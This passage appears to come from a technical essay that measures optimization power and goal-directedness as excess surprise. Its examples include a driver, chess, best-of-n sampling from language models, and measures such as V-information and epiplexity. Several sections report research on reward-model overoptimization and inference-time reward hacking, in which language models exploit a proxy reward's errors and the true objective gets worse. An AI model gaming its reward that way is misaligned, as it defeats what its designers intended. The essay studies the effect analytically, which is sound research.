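
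The first passenger thinks the driver turns at random, so each exit has a probability of one third. Each turn therefore carries 1.585 bits of surprise, and the ten turns carry 15.85. Of this total, 9.97 bits come from the car arriving at all, which the passenger's forecasts give a probability of 59/59,049, or about one in 1,000. The other 5.88 bits come from which route the driver took, because 59 routes would still be equally likely to someone who learned only that the car had arrived.

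The second passenger knows the destination and the map, and considers the 59 successful routes equally likely. At each junction, this passenger gives every exit a probability equal to the share of the remaining successful routes that use it. If 30 of the 59 begin with a left turn, turning left has a surprisal of log₂(59/30) = 0.98 bits and leaves 30 routes. The surprisals along any of the 59 routes add up to log₂ 59 = 5.88 bits.

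The third passenger also knows the destination and has the map, but cannot work out in time which turns lead there. This passenger trusts the driver and is sure of arriving, but the three exits at each junction look equally likely, so the turns still carry 15.85 bits of surprise in total.

| Passenger | Belief about arriving | Surprise at the turns |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the turns are random | 1 in 1,000 | 15.85 bits |
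| Knows the destination and the map | Certain | 5.88 bits |
| Knows the destination, cannot work out the map | Certain | 15.85 bits |

The third passenger is in a state of Vingean uncertainty. Trusting the driver removes all surprise at the result and none at the turns.

The excess portion of the 15.85 bits depends on how the driver chooses a route. If the driver is equally likely to take any of the 59 routes, 5.88 bits are entropy and 9.97 are excess. If the driver always takes the same route, all 15.85 bits are excess. In both cases the excess is at least 9.97 bits. This is also the optimization power of reaching the airport when the baseline is a driver who turns at random.

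### The least surprise a result requires

The same minimum applies to any agent. Let q(x) be the probability that the predictor gives to a whole sequence of actions x, and let e be the total for all the sequences that produce a certain result. If the agent always produces that result, its own probabilities p(x) are zero for every other sequence. For the sequences it does use,

log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] = log₂ (1/e) + log₂ [p(x) / (q(x)/e)]

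where q(x)/e is the forecast the predictor would make after learning that the agent had succeeded. Averaging over the agent's behaviour gives

excess surprise = log₂ (1/e) + KL(agent ‖ forecast given success).

The last term is never negative, so the excess surprise over the whole episode is at least log₂(1/e).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, treat together with the chain rule for KL divergence. If we replace two distributions with coarser descriptions of the same events, the KL divergence between them cannot grow. Here the coarser description records only whether the agent succeeded. For an agent that succeeds with probability s, the inequality gives

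excess surprise ≥ s log₂ (s/e) + (1 − s) log₂ [(1 − s)/(1 − e)].

If e is one in 1,000, the minimum is 9.97 bits for an agent that always succeeds, 8.50 bits for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 3.98 bits for one that succeeds half the time.

In chess, e is the chance that a player who drew moves at random from the forecasts would beat the same opponent. Suppose the Kasparov machine, which picks its moves this way, would beat the weak player in one game out of 1,000. If the real Kasparov always wins, the weak player's excess surprise must average at least 10 bits a game. The deterministic Kasparov in the earlier example caused 120 bits of excess surprise over 40 moves. The other 110 bits could come from style, such as a habit of choosing one winning move over another.

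Ten bits over 40 moves is only a quarter of a bit per move. If moves drawn from the forecasts would win one game in a million, the minimum would still be half a bit per move. One version of Allie, the network that predicts human chess moves, drew its moves from Allie's forecasts and scored 11.1% against players rated above 2400. An agent that beat those players every time would need at least 3.2 bits of excess surprise per game under the same forecasts, or 0.08 bits per move over 40 moves. An excess that small would be hard to notice, because even good predictors of human moves average about 2 bits of surprise per move.

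The minimum also helps with an objection that a reader raised to the airport example. Nobody can predict how a pinball will bounce, but everybody knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity is no genius. Another reader answered that probabilities for the individual bounces are enough to show where the ball will end up, whereas predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win. In the terms used here, e is close to 1 for the pinball, so its arrival requires almost no excess surprise. (A thermostat is a harder case. If we forecast the heating as switching on and off at random, a steady 20°C is very improbable, yet a thermostat is not intelligent.)

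The inequality also limits what an agent can do through a narrow channel. Suppose an agent acts only by sending 20 yes-or-no signals, and a predictor considers all 2²⁰ combinations equally likely. The excess surprise is then at most 20 bits, so if the agent can reliably produce a result, random signals would produce it at least about one time in a million. If the predictor was instead certain that the agent would send nothing, no such limit follows, because any signal would be infinitely surprising.

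### Keeping the best of n samples

An agent can achieve the minimum exactly by drawing whole sequences of actions from the forecast until one succeeds. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this case as an example. When a system keeps the first sample that falls in a target set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability.

Engineers more often fix the number of tries. In best-of-n selection, a system draws n responses from a language model, called the reference model, and returns the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict which responses people prefer. The system is the agent, and anyone who expects the reference model's ordinary responses is the predictor. If scores vary continuously and never tie, both measures have exact formulas, given here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is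 1.44 bits):

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

average optimization power = Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

To derive the first, we replace each score with u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. For a single response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

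The optimization power of a response is −ln(1 − u), because 1 − u is the reference model's chance of doing at least as well in one try. For a single response from the reference model, it is exponentially distributed with mean 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment. If n such bulbs are lit together, the first fails after 1/n on average, the next fails 1/(n − 1) later, and so on, until the last fails at Hₙ = 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1. The best of n responses therefore has an average optimization power of Hₙ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the KL formula from the same exponential variables, under a different name.

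| n | KL divergence | Average optimization power | Wins against a single sample | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.44 bits | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 bits | 2.16 bits | 66.7% | 120 |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 3.01 bits | 80% | 241 |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 4.88 bits | 94.1% | 482 |
| 64 | 4.58 bits | 6.84 bits | 98.5% | 722 |
| 1,024 | 8.56 bits | 10.83 bits | 99.9% | 1,204 |

With n = 1, the system selects nothing, so the KL divergence is correctly zero. Optimization power is still 1.44 bits, because it is calculated from the chance of doing at least as well as each response.

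This also explains how optimization power can exceed the KL divergence here, although it was the minimum excess surprise in the driver's case, where the airport was a target fixed in advance. If we fix a target for best-of-16 too, such as scoring in the reference model's top sixteenth, the system reaches it 64% of the time. The inequality then requires a KL divergence of at least 1.67 bits, which is less than the actual 2.65.

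The last two columns relate surprise to a capability gap. Among n + m responses, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats a rival's best of m with probability n/(n + m). This is the Elo formula for a system rated 400·log₁₀ n points above the reference model. Each doubling of n adds about 120 rating points and, once n is large, about 1 bit of excess surprise.

Yampolskiy's suggestion that surprise grows in proportion to the gap is nearly right for this family of agents once the gap exceeds a few hundred points. It holds because the agents differ from the predictor's model only in how much they select. The bits measure surprise over a whole response, so if the response is 500 tokens long, best-of-16 adds about 0.005 bits per token for a lead of 482 points.

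No other way of changing the reference model's probabilities could reach the same win rate with much less surprise. The Boltzmann optimizer, with u as each response's value, needs the least surprise, reaching a 94.1% win rate with 2.64 bits. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that a version of best-of-n with a random number of samples comes within 0.007 nats of this optimum at every level of reward.

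### When the formula overstates the divergence

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL formula is only an upper bound, although many studies treated it as exact for real language models. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula gives 2.65 bits at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

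The error is small when the system is unlikely to draw the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For n = 16 and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is less than 0.001 bits. Long answers are usually improbable enough to keep the error small, but one-word answers often aren't. Mroueh extended the upper bound to cases where different responses can receive the same score.

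### KL divergence as a measure of optimization

Researchers who train language models with reward models have used the KL divergence from the reference model in much the way Yudkowsky used optimization power. OpenAI wrote in a post that this divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". At the time, the company could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to get worse. Best-of-n would have needed about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

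Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the true objective changes along the way. Human judgments are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled the data for smaller "proxy" reward models. The researchers then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

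best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, because the language model increasingly exploits the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

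The KL divergence was therefore a useful scale within one method, but not between methods. Reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. They point out that a change unrelated to the reward can increase KL without improving either score, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect.

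This is the same problem that style causes for a predictor of chess moves. Suppose a reference model answers 10% of questions correctly, and training makes it always correct. That improvement requires a KL divergence of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Suppose the trained model also begins every answer with a phrase that the reference model used in 1% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The phrase adds 6.64 bits, which is two thirds of the new total.

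In theory, training does not have to produce mannerisms. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) groups a model's responses by the answer they contain and uses the chain rule to split the KL divergence into a part between groups and a part within them. Shifting probability between responses with the same answer does not change the reward, so a model that ideally balances reward against KL keeps the proportions within each group unchanged, and the within-group part is zero.

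According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually try to strike such a balance by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. They estimate the penalty at each token as the difference between the log probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to that token. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty did not measurably improve the gold score achievable at a given KL divergence.

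### How much improvement a given divergence allows

KL divergence does set a ceiling on improvement. Mroueh proves that if very high rewards are no more common under the reference model than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

average gain in reward ≤ σ √(2 · KL in nats).

For best-of-16, the gain can be at most 1.92σ, and with normally distributed rewards it is actually 1.77σ. The formula can also be solved for excess surprise, which extends the minimum to results that vary by degree. If an agent's results average three standard deviations better than its predictor's forecasts would produce, the excess surprise must be at least 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits.

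The ceiling disappears when extreme rewards are common enough. Suppose the reference model has a one in a million chance of a result worth a billion, and every other result is worth nothing. Raising that chance to one in 1,000 increases the average from 1,000 to a million but adds less than 0.01 bits of unpredictability. An agent can therefore greatly improve its average results and remain almost perfectly predictable, as long as the improvement comes from rare successes.

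A large divergence does not guarantee a large gain either, because the agent also has to know which results are good. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this knowledge limits the gain. If the reward model learned from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt, then under their assumptions

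average gain ≤ σ √(2 · min[KL, ln(1 + 2pM)]).

If 2pM is 1,000, for example, the ceiling stops rising at 6.9 nats, though any further divergence still makes the agent more surprising.

Aouad and colleagues tested the role of data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score each proxy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of ln M, although ln M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies.

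Too much selection can make results worse. Khalaf and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a bounded function of the proxy score, then as n increases, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, increasing n past the peak makes the system more surprising and raises its optimization power, measured by the proxy's ranking, but the results get worse by the standard its designers had in mind.

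## Predictors that know the goal, and predictors with limited computing power

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness as how much less an agent's actions would surprise a predictor who assumed that the agent pursues a particular goal than one who gave every available action the same probability. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

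### How much it helps to know the goal

For each decision, the measure compares two forecasts:

score = surprise of a uniform guess − surprise of the best forecast based on the goal

The total score is the sum of these differences, averaged over the agent's behaviour. The forecasts based on the goal have to allow for agents that pursue it badly. For every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that achieves exactly that level, and the score uses whichever of these forecasts fits best. For a single decision, they all have the form

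q(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / Σ e^(β·U(b))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a. This is the Boltzmann optimizer again, with a uniform baseline and β in the role of k.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. It gains a point if it reaches the cheese and loses one if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast has β = ln 2 and also gives that direction 80%, for an average surprise of 0.72 bits. A uniform guess costs 1 bit, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such agents a minus sign.)

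Fitting β solves the problem of units that affects Wentworth's description lengths. With β fixed at 1, the mouse that always finds the cheese would score 0.82 bits, or 0.97 if we doubled all the utilities. If we fit β instead, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

When the goal is known, the score depends only on how much expected utility the agent achieves. The logarithm of q(a) is β·U(a) minus a constant, so its average over the agent's actions depends on the agent only through the average of U(a). The same holds for a series of decisions. The score is therefore the least excess surprise that a uniform guesser could have at any agent with the same expected utility. For the goal of winning, Kasparov would score much higher than the frozen version of RYK, although both always repeat their moves. Two players with equal results would score the same even if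 their styles were very different.

If nobody knows the goal, we can calculate the score for many candidate goals and take the highest. The result depends heavily on which candidates we allow. If they include goals of performing particular actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Leaving out the variable the agent cares about can make the score misleadingly low.

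They also prove that looking far ahead is sometimes unnecessary. If an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week.

### The experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes blows it up a square. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for stepping on a cliff square, and loses 1 for stepping on any other square. The researchers widened the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal agent at each size. A small neural network represented the candidate goals. The figures below are converted to bits.

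| Size of the goal | Score for the actual goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 54.5 bits | 49.5 bits |
| 2 squares | 30.9 bits | 46.3 bits |
| 3 squares | 24.2 bits | 48.5 bits |
| 4 squares | 27.3 bits | 51.1 bits |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The scores in the last column stayed high, though, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. In the first row, the best-fitting goal scores lower than the actual one, presumably because the search over goals can miss the best candidate.

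In another experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. When 10% of its moves were random, it scored only 3.5 bits for its actual goal, but 37.7 bits for the best-fitting goal. Random moves near the cliff lose a lot of reward, so an agent could probably have earned the same reward by moving aimlessly in the safe part of the grid. The score for a known goal can therefore be very low even when the agent acts predictably most of the time.

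### What the score assumes about the predictor

To use the formula for a series of decisions, the predictor needs to know how each action affects everything that follows. The algorithm works backwards from the last decision, which is easy on a grid of 40 squares. In chess, it would have to follow every line of play to the end of the game. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be intractable for large problems, and that it requires the ability to try out different behaviours in the agent's environment.

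A club player knows that Kasparov wants to win but can't calculate U(a), the value of each move. Such a player is neither of the two predictors the measure compares, one who knows nothing about the goal and one who knows it and can work out all its implications. The driver who always reaches the airport would score 9.97 bits, but a passenger who knows the destination and can't work out the route on the map would gain none of those bits.

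A weaker predictor could replace U(a) with rough estimates, as Regan's chess model does by using an engine's evaluations. A low score could then mean that the agent isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing it through actions that the estimates rate too low.

### Objections to the score

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* tests the measure with some odd cases. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random counts as optimal pursuit of cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The critics conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

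The formula handles both cases better than the critics suggest. If the mouse's choice makes no difference to its utility, the most random behaviour that achieves this utility is a uniform choice, so the score is zero. The critics accept this for the grid without cheese, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, which removes the paradox, because a mouse's behaviour in a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way.

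Two other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If these goals never call for different actions in the grid, they all get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might reveal the true goal, but leave this to future work.

The measure also treats everything except the agent as a fixed environment with some randomness. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Game theory has methods for handling this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

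The critics also make the broader claim that no such measure can be objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that the measure uses an explicit set of goals, which makes its interpretation of the agent explicit too. A lack of objectivity matters little when measuring predictability, because predictability always depends on the predictor.

### Separating effort from ability

An agent can get a low score because it does not try or because it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures for failing to separate the two, including the one from 2024, which Everitt helped to develop. They define goal-directedness as

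(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the agent's abilities − random result)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time. The researchers separately test how accurately the model can measure a block, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5.

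Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, especially on this task, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Telling the models to try harder helped only a little. Someone who knew these models' goal and abilities would therefore still have overestimated their results.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that this definition could resolve some of its odd cases. A stone that cannot move, for example, has no ability that it fails to use. But researchers need to break a task into parts and measure the agent's ability at each one, which is difficult when the agent's abilities exceed their own.

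### Vingean agency

Demski describes how to predict a smarter agent without working out what the agent should do. Bob, the predictor, believes that Alice, the smarter agent, knows everything he knows and possibly more. He need not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as he could with the best plan he can think of. Demski calls agency in this sense Vingean agency, and regards Yudkowsky's optimization power as one way to formalize it.

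Bob's belief amounts to an inequality:

expected utility of Alice's choice ≥ expected utility of Bob's best plan for her

The inequality gives a minimum for the result but no probability for any particular action. It also gives Bob little reason to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. Everitt and colleagues' results give reason to be cautious about the inequality itself, because Alice may know more than Bob and still not make full use of what she knows.

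Vingean agency disappears once Bob understands Alice well enough to predict each of her moves directly, because her goal then adds nothing to his forecast. Demski gives the example of ants, which have little Vingean agency for someone who knows how they find food in a house. That person can still save effort by thinking of the ants more naively, as creatures that somehow always find the food.

One reader didn't see why this should be a problem. We can explain why a balloon rises by comparing the densities of gases, and this explanation is just as good even if somebody could in principle track every molecule. Demski compared the situation to thermodynamics, where entropy makes no sense without some uncertainty about the molecules. He thinks standard theories of rational choice may miss part of what agency is, because they describe an agent as if the theorist could foresee all its decisions.

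Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency, commented that a similar spectrum appears in a definition of agency that depends on the observer's computing resources. Under that definition, the same system can look like an agent to an observer with scarce computing resources but not to one with plenty. Kosoy added that Bob may still have reason to attribute beliefs to Alice that are separate from his own, since he may have seen evidence that she almost certainly hasn't seen.

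### The least surprise within a class of predictors

Measuring how surprise depends on an observer's resources requires specifying those resources. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by choosing a class V of permitted predictors, such as all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain size. If y is what the predictor has to foresee and x is what it can see, then

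V-entropy of y given x = lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) for any predictor f in V

V-information from x to y = V-entropy of y without x − V-entropy of y given x

V-entropy is the unpredictability defined in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, with surprise as the penalty, so enlarging the class of predictors V can again lower it but never raise it. If V contains every possible predictor, V-entropy is ordinary entropy. V-information can go up or down as V grows, because it is the difference between two V-entropies and both can fall.

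Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In ordinary information theory, the messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the deciphered text, because a predictor with unlimited computing power could break the cipher. For predictors that cannot break it, the V-information is close to zero until somebody deciphers the messages. Computation can therefore create usable information, so V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, which rules this out for ordinary information.

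Smolin and Wilder forecast decisions from a language model's stated probabilities. Their method fits this scheme, with simple one-number formulas as the class of predictors. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure that scores individual cases. The score is negative when the predictor would have done better to ignore x.

### One sequence, two levels of predictability

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random number, called the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. Suppose a robot turns left or right a million times by following a generator with a 128-bit seed. A predictor that knows the program and the seed is never surprised. A predictor that knows only the program but has unlimited computing power can check every possible seed against the turns so far, so its total surprise is at most 128 bits, almost all of it near the beginning.

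For predictors with realistic computing power, the turns remain almost as unpredictable as coin flips, and the total surprise is nearly a million bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for predictors whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, a standard assumption in modern cryptography.

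The two classes therefore differ by almost a million bits, although the robot does nothing clever and its program is short and fast. In practice, a programmer could build the frozen version of RYK the same way, using a secret seed to fix its choice in every position. A large difference between a weak class of predictors and a strong one can therefore arise because the agent hides information, even if it has no skill.

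### What epiplexity adds

V-entropy measures how much surprise remains, but not how much the predictor had to learn to get that far. Finzi and colleagues measure both. Among all the programs that can make a forecast within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + average total surprise

with both terms in bits. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, and its surprise is the time-bounded entropy. Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 50,000 bits of surprise and a slower 8,000-bit program leaves 30,000. If the time limit allows both, the longer program has the lower total, so the epiplexity is 8,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 30,000. If the limit excludes the longer program, the figures are 1,000 and 50,000.

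The robot with the secret seed has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because realistic predictors can learn nothing from its turns. Finzi and colleagues found the same contrast in rows of black and white cells that change according to fixed rules. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned one rule, made no progress on a second, and kept improving slowly on a third, which was the only one with high epiplexity.

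We can estimate epiplexity by training a network and adding up how much its loss on each new piece of data exceeds its final loss. This estimate is typically several times higher than one from a more rigorous method, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. In text, chess games and images, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

Epiplexity also accounts for the difficulty of learning a predictor. V-entropy limits only the predictors themselves, so the best one in a class may be impossible to find without endless data or training. Finzi and colleagues apply a single limit to training and prediction together. This is closer to the situation of a club player, who doesn't have time to study millions of grandmaster games and couldn't remember them all.

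A more powerful predictor sometimes needs to learn less. On the third rule, the models at first learned more shortcuts as their computing budgets grew. Beyond a certain budget, working through the steps one by one became the better method, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues see a similar effect in chess. A short program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching every line of play, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. A perfect player's strategy would therefore contain very little information for an observer with unlimited computing power.

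Epiplexity counts everything a predictor can usefully learn, including the agent's habits and mannerisms, so it does not measure the agent's skill. Finzi and colleagues stress that what a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task.

### Comparing two classes of predictors

With one agent and two classes of predictors, we can express the difference between the predictors in bits:

gap = V-entropy for the weaker class − V-entropy for the stronger class

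If the stronger class contains the weaker one, the gap is never negative. If the stronger class also contains a program that exactly reproduces the agent's probabilities, the gap equals the excess surprise of the best predictor in the weaker class.

We can also use the classes to put numbers on Demski's spectrum. Suppose a delivery robot makes ten left-or-right turns a day, so it has 1,024 possible routes, all equally likely. It has 128 possible destinations, with eight routes to each. All predictors can see the robot's program and its settings for the day, which determine the destination and the route, but only some can run the program.

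| What the predictors can do | Surprise without being told the destination | Surprise when told the destination | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither read the map nor run the program | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Read the map | 10 bits | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| Run the program | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the robot's goal helps only the predictors in the middle. The weakest cannot work out what the goal implies, and the strongest don't need it. This fits Kosoy's comment that agency can depend on the observer's resources, but it adds a lower limit, since predictors also need some computing power before a goal helps them foresee actions. (The weakest predictors can still be confident that the robot will arrive, which is Bob's position with Alice.)

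A predictor can be better at the agent's task without belonging to a larger class, as Stockfish's poor predictions of human moves show. A comparison of computing power also requires that the predictors see the same information. Maia-2's lead over the earlier Maia networks doesn't measure the effect of computing power alone, because Maia-2 also saw the players' ratings.

Researchers have to estimate V-entropy by training a predictor, and the best one they find gives only an upper limit. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of V-information become reliable with enough data, provided that the class of predictors isn't too flexible and its members never give extremely low probabilities. If no predictor gives an action less than one chance in 10,000, the figure for AlphaGo's move 37, the guaranteed margin of error at 95% confidence is at least 0.72 bits with 10,000 decisions and 0.07 bits with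 a million. The actual error is usually smaller, but there is no guaranteed margin for predictors that may give an action zero probability.

An agent that is unpredictable to one class of predictors, such as one type of small neural network, may be fairly predictable to another class of similar power. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested methods that try to remove sensitive information, such as a person's gender, from data. On three datasets, the methods hid this information well from the kind of neural network they had trained against, but other kinds could still recover some of it.

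The class that matters most for human predictors is the hardest to specify, because nobody can list all the forecasts that a club player could make in three minutes. Researchers could replace the player with a small network, but the result would then describe the network. They could also ask club players for their forecasts, but this would measure how surprised those players were, not how well someone with their abilities could have predicted.
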